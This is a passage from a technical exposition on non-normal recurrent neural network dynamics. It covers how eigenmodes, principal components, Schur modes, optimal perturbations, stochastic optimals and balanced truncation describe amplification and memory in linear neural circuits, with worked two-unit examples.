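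The sum over kick ages shows where the extra variance comes from. In the random network, a kick of age $k$ contributes $g^k$ per unit on average. In the normal network, it contributes the average of $|\lambda|^{2k}$, which is $g^k/(k+1)$. These contributions are equal for a fresh kick ($k=0$), but after one step the random network retains twice as much variance as its eigenvalues alone would imply, and after nine steps ten times as much. The extra variance comes from the combined effect of many small couplings, rather than from one large coupling as in the two-unit example.

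The difference is greatest in the top PCs. As $g$ approaches 1, the largest PC variance in the random network grows as $2/(1-g)^2$, whereas in the normal network it can't exceed $1/(1-g)$. Zavatone-Veth finds that the variance of the random network's $k$-th PC falls off as $1/k^2$ further down the ranking. The same calculation for the normal matrix gives $1/k$, because the fraction of eigenvalues with $1/(1-|\lambda|^2)$ above a large value $x$ is roughly $1/x$.

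How steeply a recorded network's PC variances fall is not a reliable way to tell how non-normal the network is, because other things affect the slope too. The analogous random network in continuous time has an exponent of 4/3 instead of 2, according to a calculation by Feng that Zavatone-Veth cites. Both networks are non-normal and have the same kind of random connections. They differ only in the update rule, which most modellers would regard as a technicality. For comparison, recordings across several regions of the mouse brain have given exponents between 0.75 and 0.8, and a symmetric random matrix in continuous time gives 2/3.

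The distribution of the eigenvalues also matters, perhaps more. Tiberi and colleagues built large random matrices in which they could choose the eigenvalues and the overlap of the eigenvectors separately. They studied networks on the edge of instability and measured covariance over long time windows. With orthogonal eigenvectors and eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc, the PC variances fell with an exponent of 1. Increasing the overlap made them fall faster, but the effect was weak until the overlap became large. Changing the density of eigenvalues near the edge of instability moved the exponent over a much wider range. An ordinary Gaussian random matrix has an exponent of 1.5 in the same setting. Its eigenvalues fill the same disc, so the difference must come from its eigenvectors, which overlap strongly and, unlike those in Tiberi and colleagues' basic construction, are tightly correlated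 with the eigenvalues.

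## Recurrent circuits that work through transients

Activity in the two-unit example triples before it decays, although both eigenmodes shrink at every step. Several models of brain circuits rely on this kind of growth, either to amplify a stimulus quickly or to hold a memory longer than a single neuron could. The eigenvalues of these models give almost no indication of either ability, and the activity patterns responsible often don't resemble any eigenmode.

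### The Schur decomposition

Henrici's measure of non-normality came from rotating the axes until the matrix became triangular. The rotated form is the *Schur decomposition*, which is useful in its own right. Christodoulou, Vogels and Agnes (2022), in *Regimes and mechanisms of transient amplification in abstract and biological neural networks*, write it as

$$W = U(\Lambda + T)U^\dagger.$$

The columns of $U$ are orthogonal unit-length patterns called Schur modes, $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues on its diagonal, and $T$ has entries only above the diagonal. ($U^\dagger$ is the conjugate transpose. One can keep everything real by giving each complex pair of eigenvalues a 2×2 block.)

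The construction starts with any unit-length eigenvector as the first axis. The matrix only scales this vector, so the first column of the matrix in the new basis has an eigenvalue at the top and zeros below. The construction then repeats this step on the remaining block, in the space perpendicular to the first axis, until no dimensions are left. It works for every square matrix, including those without a full set of eigenvectors.

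The entry of $T$ in row $a$ and column $b$ is the strength with which pattern $b$ drives pattern $a$. All nonzero entries lie above the diagonal, so influence runs only from later patterns to earlier ones. We can therefore describe any linear network as a set of orthogonal patterns, each of which acts on itself with its eigenvalue and feeds forward to the patterns before it. In a normal network, $T = 0$ and the Schur modes are the eigenmodes.

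The links depend on the order in which the eigenvectors are chosen. The two-unit example is already in Schur form, with unit 2 driving unit 1 at strength 2. Starting from the fast eigenvector instead gives a slow pattern along $(1, 5)$ that drives a fast pattern along $(5, -1)$, again at strength 2. Both descriptions are correct. The sum of the squared links is the same in every ordering, but the direction of the link between the slow and fast patterns is not, so a claim that one Schur mode drives another is incomplete without the ordering.

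The links alone don't determine the amount of amplification either. Christodoulou and colleagues built 200-dimensional triangular matrices, held the overall size of $T$ at 75, and changed only the eigenvalues. When the real and imaginary parts each spanned a range of 10, the network amplified just 2 of 200 orthogonal starting states, and only slightly. When both ranges were reduced to 1, it amplified almost half of them, and a starting state of size 1 could grow to around 100,000. Narrowing only the imaginary range also increased amplification, which surprised them because it changes neither the links nor the decay rates. It does, however, make the eigenvectors more nearly parallel.

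### Balanced amplification

The best-known application of these one-way links is a circuit with one excitatory and one inhibitory population, which Murphy and Miller analysed in 2009. Models of cortex usually run in continuous time with a leak,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + Wx + \text{input},$$

where the unit of time is a neuron's own time constant. A mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the connectivity $W$ then decays at rate $1-\lambda$, so the network is stable if every eigenvalue of $W$ has a real part below 1. Suppose that excitatory activity affects both populations with weight 4 and inhibitory activity affects both with weight $-5$:

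$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -5 \\ 4 & -5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix maps the sum pattern $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$ and the difference pattern $(1,-1)$ to $(9,9)$. The two patterns are orthogonal, and in their axes the connectivity is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 9 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

So the difference drives the sum with strength 9, the sum weakly inhibits itself, and the difference receives no recurrent input. If excitation slightly exceeds inhibition, both populations receive the same strong net excitation and rise together. Their joint activity then produces slightly more inhibition than excitation, which brings them back down.

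Start with a difference of size 1 and no sum. The difference decays as $e^{-t}$, and the sum follows

$$s(t) = 9\,(e^{-t} - e^{-2t}),$$

which peaks at 2.25 after 0.69 time constants. Under a steady input of size 1 to the difference, the sum settles at 4.5. A normal network could also amplify a steady input 4.5-fold, but only through an eigenmode with $1/(1-\lambda) = 4.5$, and $1/(1-\lambda)$ is also that mode's time constant. It would take 10.4 time constants to reach 90% of its final response, compared with 3.0 for the excitatory-inhibitory circuit. Normal networks always pay for amplification with slowness, and this circuit avoids the cost because its gain comes from the link of strength 9 and not from an eigenvalue near 1.

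The eigenvalues of $W$ are $-1$ and 0, so both modes decay at least as fast as the activity of an isolated neuron. The eigenvectors also reveal little about the amplification. They point along $(1,1)$ and $(5,4)$, only 6.3 degrees apart, and in both of them the two populations are active together. Neither resembles the difference pattern, where the amplification starts.

Murphy and Miller call this mechanism *balanced amplification*. *Active filtering*, a review of recurrent circuits in sensory cortex, links it to the speed of cortical responses, which begin when a stimulus appears and end within a few tens of milliseconds after it disappears. This speed rules out amplification by a very slow mode. But a circuit with no recurrent amplification would be just as fast, so speed alone is fairly weak evidence for balanced amplification.

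### When activity can grow

Bondanelli and Ostojic (2018), in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, use a simple test for whether a stable network can amplify anything. Without input, the squared length of the state changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\|x\|^2}{dt} = 2\,x^\top(W - I)\,x = 2\,x^\top(W_S - I)\,x, \qquad W_S = \frac{W + W^\top}{2}.$$

The second equality holds because $x^\top W x$ is a single number and so equals its transpose $x^\top W^\top x$, which means only the symmetric part $W_S$ contributes. The fastest possible growth, relative to the current length, is the largest eigenvalue of $W_S$ minus 1, so some starting state grows if and only if that eigenvalue exceeds 1.

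The eigenvalues of $W$ do not capture this because they describe only states that $W$ maps to multiples of themselves. A state that $W$ maps partly onto another direction can grow faster than any of these. For a normal matrix, the largest eigenvalue of $W_S$ equals the largest real part among the eigenvalues of $W$, so a stable normal network never amplifies. The largest eigenvalue of $W_S$ can exceed that value when $W$ is non-normal. In the excitatory-inhibitory circuit, the eigenvalues of $W$ are 0 and $-1$, while the largest eigenvalue of $W_S$ is 4.03. The corresponding starting state is almost pure excitatory activity and initially grows at a rate of 3.03 per time constant. Bondanelli and Ostojic find that when inhibition is only slightly stronger than excitation, the excitatory weight must exceed roughly 1 for amplification to occur.

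The test also applies to large random networks with connection variance $g/N$, which are non-normal throughout their stable range, $g < 1$. Averaging $W$ with its transpose halves the variance of each entry, and the largest eigenvalue of the resulting symmetric matrix is $\sqrt{2g}$, so growth is possible only for $g$ between 0.5 and 1. (Bondanelli and Ostojic give this range in terms of the scaled standard deviation, $\sqrt g$, as $1/\sqrt2$ to 1.) A random network therefore amplifies only when it is fairly close to instability, where it also has slow modes, whereas the excitatory-inhibitory circuit can amplify without slow modes.

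The test concerns only the onset of growth. The singular value decomposition of $e^{(W-I)t}$, the matrix that carries the initial state to the state at time $t$, gives the inputs that a network amplifies most by that time. In a stable network, any input pattern with a gain above 1 must differ from its output pattern. An amplified response therefore passes through at least two dimensions and can't be described as a single pattern that grows and shrinks.

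### Memory without a slow mode

Memory is perhaps a more surprising use of transients, because eigenvalues are supposed to measure persistence. The standard model of a circuit that remembers a quantity is the *line attractor*. Its connectivity is symmetric and has one eigenvalue of exactly 1, so activity along that eigenmode neither grows nor decays, and its amplitude stores the quantity. *Memory without Feedback in a Neural Network* (Goldman, 2009) demonstrated an alternative in which each activity pattern in a chain drives the next and none sustains itself.

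Let pattern 1 receive the input and let each pattern drive the next with strength 1. After a brief pulse, the activity of pattern $i$ is

$$x_i(t) = \frac{t^{\,i-1}e^{-t}}{(i-1)!},$$

which peaks at $t = i-1$. A readout that adds up all $N$ patterns has the value

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i(t) = e^{-t}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{t^j}{j!},$$

and this stays close to 1 until $t$ approaches $N$, because the sum on the right is the beginning of the series for $e^t$. With 100 patterns, the readout is at 98% of its initial value after 80 time constants, about half after 100, and 3% after 120. Since responses to successive inputs add up, the same readout also integrates everything that arrived within the window.

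Every eigenvalue of this connectivity is zero. With the leak, the formula from eigenvalue to time constant gives one neuronal time constant, which underestimates how long the memory lasts by a factor of 100. The matrix has only one eigenvector, the last pattern in the chain, so a list of the network's eigenmodes would miss the other 99 dimensions. The Schur decomposition still recovers the chain.

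The eigenvalues are also extremely sensitive to small changes in the connections. Adding a connection of strength $10^{-10}$ from the last pattern back to the first moves all of them from 0 to a circle of radius 0.79, because they must then satisfy $\lambda^{100} = 10^{-10}$. The network's response to a pulse hardly changes over the first 100 time constants, because the new connection feeds back almost no activity.

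Each pattern can involve the whole population rather than a single neuron. The wiring then looks fully recurrent, and the chain appears only after a change of axes. Goldman shows that the mechanism works in such networks as well as in literally feedforward ones.

In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describe chains as more robust than line attractors to mistuned connections, though a chain's memory can't outlast roughly $N$ time constants. But while that memory lasts, the chain's readout can drift as fast as the line attractor's. If every connection is 1% too strong, the line attractor's activity and the chain's summed readout both grow as $e^{0.01t}$, and after 80 time constants both are more than double their proper value. The line attractor has become unstable and keeps growing, whereas the chain's eigenvalues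 are still zero and its activity still dies away at the end.

### Noise limits on memory

The chain above was free of noise. To include it, return to the discrete-time network with matrix $A$ and independent noise of variance 1 in every unit, and suppose that a pulse of size 1 enters along a unit-length direction $v$. After $k$ steps the pulse contributes $A^kv$ to the state, on top of noise with the stationary covariance $\Sigma$. The best linear readout can detect it with a squared signal-to-noise ratio of

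$$J_k = (A^kv)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(A^kv).$$

Adding this up over all $k$ gives a total memory $J$ for the input direction $v$.

Summing $J$ over $N$ orthogonal input directions gives the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$, which is $N$, because the products $A^k(A^k)^\top$ sum to $\Sigma$. Each product is the contribution to the stationary covariance from kicks that arrived $k$ steps earlier. The average memory per input direction is therefore exactly 1 in every stable linear network. Every direction has exactly 1 in a normal network, but in a non-normal network some directions can have more, at most $N$, if others have less.

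The two-unit example shows how uneven the division can be. Input through unit 2 has a total memory of 1.93 out of a possible 2, which leaves 0.07 for input through unit 1, even though unit 1 on its own is the slow eigenmode. A pulse into unit 1 decays slowly, but it is obscured by all the noise that unit 2 has passed to unit 1.

A chain can come close to the limit if each link amplifies its input. With a gain of 1 per link, noise accumulates at every stage, and a pulse that has travelled $k$ links has a squared signal-to-noise ratio of $1/(k+1)$. For 100 units, the total memory is only 5.2. With a gain of 2, the early noise grows along with the signal and the later noise becomes negligible by comparison, so the ratio never falls below 0.75 and the total memory is 75. But the signal would have to grow by a factor of $2^{99}$ along the chain.

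Neurons have a limited range, so a more realistic chain would spread the signal over more neurons as it grows. If stage $k$ consists of $k$ neurons, each neuron can carry a signal of constant size, and the squared ratio falls only logarithmically, to 0.19 at stage 100. But 100 such stages need 5,050 neurons, and the number of steps the memory lasts is proportional to the square root of the number of neurons. *Nearly Extensive Sequential Memory Lifetime* (2012) finds that networks of nonlinear neurons can do much better than square-root scaling, so this limit doesn't necessarily apply to the brain.

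### Loading a memory

The same asymmetry matters when putting information into a circuit that does have a persistent mode. Among inputs of a fixed size, one in the shape of the mode is usually not the best choice.

Let $b$ be the input pattern, with length 1, and let $r_1$ and $\ell_1$ be the right and left eigenvectors of the slowest mode. After a long delay the faster modes have vanished and the state is approximately

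$$\lambda_1^k\,(\ell_1^\top b)\;r_1.$$

The activity always ends up in the shape $r_1$, and its size is largest when $b$ points along $\ell_1$. In the two-unit example, $\ell_1$ points along $(1,5)$, which is 79 degrees from the persistent mode that eventually holds the memory. An input in this direction leaves 5.1 times as much activity as an input of the same size along the mode. The input that produces the most activity after one step is the top right singular vector of $A$, which is 67 degrees from the mode. As the delay grows, the best input direction moves from 67 to 79 degrees away from the mode.

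An optimally loaded memory therefore changes its pattern over time. In the example, the best input starts at $(0.20, 0.98)$, mostly in unit 2, and five steps later the state is $(2.86, 0.03)$, almost entirely in unit 1. A decoder trained on early activity would fail on late activity even though the stored information is in one ordinary decaying eigenmode throughout, so a changing pattern does not by itself imply a chain.

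Ritter and Chadwick (2026) contrast attractor models of working memory, in which a stable population state stores the contents for the whole delay, with functionally feedforward models, in which a sequence of activity spans the delay. The two-unit example blurs this common distinction because it has a feedforward stage followed by persistent activity. Telling the models apart requires looking at whether the activity pattern eventually stops changing.

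### Principal components of a rank-one network

All of this raises the question of what PCA would find in such circuits. There is an exact answer for networks whose connectivity has rank one,

$$W = c\,m\,n^\top,$$

where $m$ and $n$ have length 1. The network reads out the amount of activity along $n$ and feeds it back along $m$. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is $\lambda = c\rho$, with $\rho = m^\top n$, and the corresponding eigenvector is $m$. Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, solved the continuous-time case with independent noise of equal strength in every unit. The covariance is

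$$\Sigma = \frac12\left\{I + \frac{c}{2-\lambda}\left[n m^\top + m n^\top + \frac{c}{1-\lambda}\,m m^\top\right]\right\}.$$

An unconnected unit would have a variance of $1/2$, which serves as the noise level here. All but two of the PCs have exactly this variance. The other two lie in the plane of $m$ and $n$, and their variances are $\tfrac12(1+\eta_\pm)$, where

$$\eta_\pm = \frac{c}{2(2-\lambda)}\left[2\rho + \frac{c}{1-\lambda} \pm \sqrt{\Bigl(2\rho + \frac{c}{1-\lambda}\Bigr)^2 + 4(1-\rho^2)}\,\right].$$

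If $m$ and $n$ aren't parallel, the square root is larger than the term before it, so $\eta_+$ is positive and $\eta_-$ negative. One PC has more variance than the noise level and the other has less.

Take $c = 2$ and orthogonal $m$ and $n$, so that every eigenvalue of $W$ is zero. The amplified PC has variance 1.71 and lies along $2.41\,m + n$, which is 22.5 degrees from $m$. The suppressed PC has variance 0.29 and is 22.5 degrees from $n$. Neither is an eigenvector of $W$. Nothing in the network inhibits $n$, and the variance along $n$ is still exactly 0.5. The suppressed PC has a lower variance because activity along $m$ and activity along $n$ are positively correlated, so subtracting a little of $m$ from $n$ cancels some of the variance they share.

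The excitatory-inhibitory circuit is also of this kind, with $m$ along $(1,1)$ and $n$ along $(4,-5)$. Under equal independent noise, its first PC accounts for 97.7% of the variance and is 12 degrees from the sum pattern. The second PC is therefore 12 degrees from the difference pattern, and its variance of 0.17 is about a third of the noise level. Keeping only the PCs with large variance would discard the pattern that produces the amplification. In a larger network of this type, that pattern would rank last, below hundreds of PCs that contain only noise.

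The noise matters as much here as in the symmetric network. Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues show that if a single noise source reaches all units through a fixed pattern $u$, activity stays in the plane of $m$ and $u$. The vector $n$ then affects only the amount of activity along $m$, and if $u$ and $n$ are orthogonal, the network behaves as if it had no connections.

The leak matters too. In a discrete-time network without one, $x(t+1) = Wx(t) + \text{noise}$, the Lyapunov equation gives

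$$\Sigma = I + c^2\,(n^\top\Sigma\,n)\,m m^\top.$$

The first PC is then exactly $m$, no direction falls below the noise level, and the PCs don't reveal $n$. With leaky units, $m$ and $n$ mix because each unit still holds some of its own recent noise when that noise returns through the recurrent connections. Only some trained networks have leaky units, so one can't assume that low-variance PCs will reveal the input directions.

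### Strong connections and the EP condition

Amplification increases with $c$ in the rank-one formulas, but *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (Wan and Rosenbaum, 2026) shows that strong non-normality does not guarantee that a network with a few very strong connectivity patterns will concentrate its activity in a few dimensions. The networks in the paper are stable, and their connectivity combines a low-rank part, with singular values that grow with network size, and a random part of moderate strength. Each unit receives a different input that changes slowly, so the response is close to the steady state $(I-W)^{-1}\times\text{input}$.

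The first comparison was between two networks, each with a single dominant singular value of about 10. In the symmetric network, the dominant part was $-10\,uu^\top$ for a random unit vector $u$. The response was high-dimensional, and the variance along $u$ was more than 132 times smaller than along a random direction. In the non-normal network, the dominant part sent activity from a direction $v$ to an orthogonal direction $u$. One PC captured over 40% of the variance, and every other PC captured less than 2%. So far, this fits the idea that non-normality produces low-dimensional activity.

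A network with two strong patterns breaks the rule. Suppose that pattern 2 drives pattern 1 with strength 20 and pattern 1 inhibits pattern 2 with strength 5. Within this plane,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 20 \\ -5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-W)^{-1} = \frac{1}{101}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 20 \\ -5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is far from normal because its two connection strengths are very different. Yet a unit input to pattern 2 produces a response of only 0.2 in pattern 1. Without the return connection, the same input produces a response of 20. The strong link is present in both cases, but the return connection suppresses the activity that feeds it.

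The relevant property is *EP*, which sometimes stands for "equal projectors". A matrix is EP if its column space, the set of patterns it can produce, is the same as its row space, the set of patterns it responds to. Every normal matrix is EP, but so is the matrix above, because its row and column spaces are both the whole plane. A rank-one matrix $c\,mn^\top$ is EP only if $m$ and $n$ are parallel. Wan and Rosenbaum prove that activity can be low-dimensional in their setting only if some direction in the row space is nearly orthogonal to the entire column space. Activity therefore remains high-dimensional if every direction in the row space partially overlaps with the column space, even if the low-rank part is not EP. They could not prove the converse, that near-orthogonality always makes activity low-dimensional, although all their simulations agreed with it.

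In these examples, the eigenvalues did not distinguish high-dimensional responses from low-dimensional ones. Both occurred with and without large negative eigenvalues.

The result also limits balanced amplification. In the excitatory-inhibitory circuit, the overlap between $m$ and $n$ is small but not zero, at $-0.11$. Multiplying all the weights by 10 raises the steady response of the sum to the difference only from 4.5 to 8.2, and no further scaling can take it past 9. The circuit also has rank one only because its two rows are identical. In a large network where the average connection strengths between the populations are strong and otherwise arbitrary, the dominant part has rank two and is EP. Wan and Rosenbaum simulated such a network and found that an input uniform within each population produced a response 13 times smaller than a random input did. Amplifying the overall level of activity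 in a strongly connected circuit therefore requires fairly precise balance, though patterns that vary within a population may not be suppressed.

### What recordings can show

Recordings support some features of these models. Cortical responses are fast, and Wan and Rosenbaum cite evidence that the visual cortex of monkeys responds to high-dimensional stimuli with high-dimensional activity, as an EP network would. Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues note that activity is often low-dimensional in frontal and associative areas but not necessarily in sensory ones. They suggest that $m$ and $n$ might overlap positively in the former and negatively in the latter. This explanation comes from a model, and no one has measured $m$ and $n$ in these areas.

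Identifying the mechanism is much harder, as Qian and colleagues showed. They simulated a line attractor and a feedforward chain that both integrated an input, recorded 5% of the neurons in each, and fitted a low-dimensional linear model to each recording. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had a single slow eigenmode, with a time constant more than 64 times the next longest. Earlier work had taken a ratio above 2 as a sign of a line attractor, but the chain's slow mode was an artefact.

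In a tractable version driven by noise, they proved that this gets worse as the chain grows. If the number of recorded neurons stays fixed while the chain lengthens, the leading eigenvalue of the fitted connectivity approaches 1 and the others approach 0, although every true eigenvalue is 0. But when the true network is normal, the fit never overestimates the longest timescale. The error arises for the same reason that regressing the first PC of the two-unit example on its own past inflated the time constant. In both cases, drive from unobserved directions looks like persistence. Researchers often choose the smallest model that explains a given share of the variance, which makes the error more likely because a small model can't contain a long chain.

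Qian and colleagues conclude that one has to perturb activity directly to confirm an attractor. In a line attractor, the effect of a push along the persistent mode lasts indefinitely, whenever the push occurs, whereas in a chain of $N$ patterns, the effect of a push to pattern $i$ lasts for only about $N-i$ more time constants, so pushes to later patterns should fade sooner.

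## Decompositions built from inputs, outputs and perturbations

Qian and colleagues recommend perturbing a network directly, but eigenmodes and PCs aren't enough to choose the perturbation. In a non-normal network, the most effective perturbation can lie far from every eigenmode, and PCs describe the resulting activity, not what produced it. Several other decompositions start from perturbations, inputs or outputs. They all recover the eigenmodes in the symmetric network when both units have equal noise and both are read out, but they give quite different results in the two-unit example.

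### The perturbation that grows most

The *propagator* $A^k$ maps a starting state to the state $k$ steps later. Farrell and Ioannou (2002), in *Optimal Perturbation of Uncertain Systems*, define the *optimal perturbation* for a given time as the starting state of length 1 that has the largest expected size at that time. It is the first right singular vector of $A^k$, and the first singular value is the factor by which it grows. The lecture notes *Transient growth* prove this using the decomposition $A^k = USV^\top$. $U$ and $V$ leave lengths unchanged, so all the growth comes from $S$, and it is greatest when the input lies entirely along the right singular vector with the largest singular value.

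For three steps of the two-unit example,

$$A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.729 & 3.02 \\ 0 & 0.125 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The optimal perturbation is $(0.23, 0.97)$, mostly activity in unit 2, and after three steps it becomes $(3.11, 0.12)$. The network can amplify activity most over three steps, by a factor of 3.11. This is less than the cube of the largest one-step gain, $2.24^3 = 11.2$, because the first step moves most of the activity into unit 1, where the next step only shrinks it.

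Optimal perturbations are central to Farrell and Ioannou's theory of stability, which they developed for the atmosphere and other fluids. Classical stability analysis tests whether any mode grows in the long run. *Generalized stability theory part I* (Farrell and Ioannou, 1996) extended it to growth over short periods. *Perturbation Growth and Structure in Time Dependent Flows* (Farrell and Ioannou, 1999) covers dynamics that keep changing by replacing $A^k$ with the propagator of a time-dependent system, which in discrete time is a product of different matrices. This matters for trained recurrent networks because their linear approximation differs from one state to the next, so no single matrix has eigenmodes that describe the whole trajectory. If the matrices are random, the size of the final state is random too, but the 2002 paper shows that one fixed starting state still maximises the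 expected squared size. That starting state is the leading eigenvector of the average of $\Phi^\top\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the random propagator.

The user has to choose both the time span and the *norm*, the way of measuring the size of a state. Monahan makes the choice of norm explicit by measuring squared size as $x^\top M x$ for some matrix $M$, which turns the problem into a generalised eigenvalue problem. Kinetic energy is a natural choice for a fluid, but the right choice for a neural network is less clear. Whether any state grows at all can depend on the norm. If we measure squared size in the two-unit example as $x_1^2 + 100x_2^2$, no state ever grows, because activity in unit 2 now counts as large from the start. Singular vectors also don't show which inputs the network receives, and the optimal perturbation might never occur.

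### Stochastic optimals

Most networks receive noise continually, not one push. To find out which noise matters most, suppose that all of it enters along a unit-length direction $b$ with variance 1. A kick that arrived $k$ steps ago contributes $\|A^kb\|^2$ to the total variance today, so the total is

$$b^\top W b, \qquad W = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(A^k)^\top A^k.$$

$W$ satisfies $W = A^\top W A + I$, which is the earlier Lyapunov equation with $A$ and $A^\top$ exchanged. Farrell and Ioannou (1993), in *Stochastic forcing of the linearized Navier-Stokes equations*, call the continuous-time version the back Lyapunov equation. The eigenvectors of $W$, called *stochastic optimals*, are noise directions ranked by the variance they produce, just as PCs are directions ranked by the variance they contain. Each term of the sum for $W$ is the matrix from the optimal-perturbation problem for one value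 of $k$, so a stochastic optimal is a sort of compromise between the optimal perturbations for all times.

For the two-unit example,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5.26 & 17.2 \\ 17.2 & 75.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first stochastic optimal lies 77 degrees from unit 1's axis and 75 degrees from the first PC. Noise of variance 1 along this direction alone would produce a total variance of 79.3, or 98.4% of what the network has when noise enters both units. Noise along the first PC would produce only 6.4, which is 8%. So the first PC contains nearly all the variance, and noise that enters along it causes almost none. (The leading eigenvalue of $W$ is the same as the variance of the first PC. That is always true for two units with equal noise, but not for larger networks.)

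Farrell and Ioannou studied fluid flowing through a channel, where disturbances can extract energy from the main flow even when every mode decays. They found that noise could maintain far more variance in this flow than in a fluid at rest, and that neither the noise patterns responsible nor the resulting responses were modes of the flow. Researchers had proposed building simplified models of such flows by keeping only the top PCs. Farrell and Ioannou considered this too restrictive, since in a strongly non-normal system those PCs are unlikely to contain the important forcing patterns. The two-unit example supports their view, since its first PC captures less than 7% of the squared length of the first stochastic optimal.

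A few forcing patterns can account for much of the variance even in very large models. The slide *Observability and Stochastic Optimals (SOs)* describes a case with about 100,000 forcing dimensions, where the first stochastic optimal accounts for about 65% of the variance over periods of 10 to 90 days.

### Controllability: what inputs can reach

Control engineers ask related questions about systems with specified inputs and outputs. Let inputs enter through a matrix $B$ and let the output be $y = Cx$, where the rows of $C$ are readouts. The *controllability Gramian* is

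$$W_c = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}A^kBB^\top(A^k)^\top.$$

This is the same sum over kick ages that gave the stationary covariance, with $Q = BB^\top$. So when the input is white (independent from step to step, with variance 1 in every channel), the controllability Gramian is the activity covariance, and its eigenvectors are the PCs. Kumar, Frank and Bouchard (2024) point out in *Identifying Feedforward and Feedback Controllable Subspaces of Neural Population Dynamics* that control theorists have known this for decades, but most neuroscientists who use PCA have not noticed it.

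The Gramian also relates PCs to the energy needed to drive the network. If the *energy* of an input is its squared size summed over all steps, the smallest energy that can bring the network from rest to a state $x$ is $x^\top W_c^{-1}x$. States in high-variance directions therefore take less energy to reach. In the two-unit example, the minimum energy is 0.79 for reaching $(0,1)$ but only 0.013 for reaching $(1,0)$. Pushing unit 1 directly to a value of 1 would take an energy of 1, much more than pushing unit 2 in advance and letting the network amplify the push. Kumar and colleagues use this to characterise the top PCs as spanning the subspace, among those of the same dimension, in which an input of fixed energy can reach the largest volume of states.

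This reading of PCs depends on the input being white and entering through the assumed $B$. Kumar and colleagues assume white noise because neural recordings don't include the inputs. If noise entered only unit 1, unit 2 would always be silent. A researcher who treated the recorded covariance as a measure of the network's general controllability would conclude that unit 2 is unreachable, even though it is the best place to apply input.

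### Observability: what reaches the output

The *observability Gramian* starts from the other end:

$$W_o = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(A^k)^\top C^\top C A^k.$$

If the network starts in state $x$ and receives no further input, the squared size of its output, summed over all later steps, is $x^\top W_o x$. A perturbation of a given size therefore has the largest total effect on the output when it points along the leading eigenvector of $W_o$. When every unit is part of the output, $C = I$ and $W_o$ is the matrix $W$ from the last calculation, so the stochastic optimals are the eigenvectors of $W_o$ in this special case.

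Changing the readout can change the ranking completely. Suppose that only unit 2 counts as output. Unit 1 has no influence on unit 2, so

$$W_o = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.33 \end{pmatrix},$$

and activity in unit 1 has no effect on the output at any time. A perturbation of size 1 along the first PC has a total squared effect of 0.0013, although this PC still carries 98.4% of the variance.

Both Gramians are sums over infinitely many steps, so they exist only if every relevant mode decays. Stopping the sum at a finite time allows for an unstable mode or a perfect memory, but the ranking then depends on the stopping time. Choosing the input and output is a more awkward problem. An engineer usually knows them from the system's design, but a layer in the middle of a network has many sources and destinations, and two researchers could reasonably choose different ones.

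### Balanced truncation

To simplify a system, one wants to discard the directions that matter little, judged by both how easily inputs reach them and how much they affect the output. Both criteria are needed because a direction can rank high on one and low on the other. Rudolf Kalman's earlier theory used a yes-or-no test, removing states that no input could reach or that could not be detected from the output. Moore (1981), in *Principal component analysis in linear systems*, replaced this with a graded test because an arbitrarily small change in a model can change how many dimensions count as reachable. If inputs enter only unit 1 of the example, unit 2 is unreachable, but adding a connection of strength $10^{-10}$ from unit 1 to unit 2 makes every state reachable in principle.

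His method changes coordinates so that the two Gramians become equal and diagonal. It factors $W_c = FF^\top$, then finds the eigenvalues $h_1^2 \geq h_2^2 \geq \dots$ and eigenvectors of $F^\top W_oF$. The eigenvectors, suitably rescaled, give the new coordinates, in which both Gramians have the *Hankel singular values* $h_1, h_2, \dots$ on the diagonal. Bringing the $i$-th new coordinate to size 1 takes energy $1/h_i$, and the output that follows has energy $h_i$, so $h_i^2$ is the ratio of output energy to input energy. Moore called this form of the model "internally balanced". Discarding the coordinates with small $h_i$ is called *balanced truncation*.

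One can also compute $h_i^2$ directly as the eigenvalues of $W_cW_o$. For the two-unit example with both units driven and both read out, these eigenvalues are 584.1 and 17.1, so the Hankel singular values are 24.2 and 4.1. If only unit 2 is read out, they are 1.33 and 0. Balanced truncation then discards unit 1, which has 98.3% of the variance, and the output doesn't change.

Balanced truncation comes with a guarantee, which Dale Enns and Keith Glover proved in the 1980s. Measure the size of an input or output as the square root of its energy. For any input, the reduced model's output then differs from the true output by at most

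$$2\,(h_{r+1} + \dots + h_n)$$

times the size of the input, where $r$ is the number of coordinates kept. Keeping one coordinate of the two-unit example gives a bound of 8.3. The largest response of the full network is 41.3 times the input, so the guaranteed error is 20% of that. Direct calculation gives a true worst case of 6.0. Since the bound covers every possible input, it doesn't get tighter when the actual inputs are confined to a few directions. Dhor and Chen prove a sharper version for that situation.

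We can compare the result with the two simpler ways of reducing this network to one variable. One keeps only the slow eigenmode. The other keeps only the first PC and projects the dynamics, inputs and outputs onto it.

| What the one-variable model keeps | Its time constant (steps) | Largest error, relative to input |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced coordinate | 15.6 | 6.0 |
| Slow eigenmode | 9.5 | 10.2 |
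| First PC | 25.6 | 42.4 |

The PC model does slightly worse than a model that always predicts zero response, which would have an error of 41.3. The projection discards nearly all input to unit 2, which produces the large responses. Fitting the input weights separately would fix much of this. The balanced coordinate avoids the problem because, like an eigenmode, it has a separate pattern and readout. Its pattern is proportional to $(12.4, 1)$, which is close to the first PC, but its readout is proportional to $(1, 3.5)$, so it is 3.5 times as sensitive to unit 2 as to unit 1.

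The balanced model's time constant matches neither mode of the network. It is longer than the slow mode's because a single decaying variable has to fit both the rise and the fall of the transient. The balanced model is better than the slow eigenmode for predicting outputs, but worse for estimating how quickly the effect of an input fades.

### Dynamical components analysis

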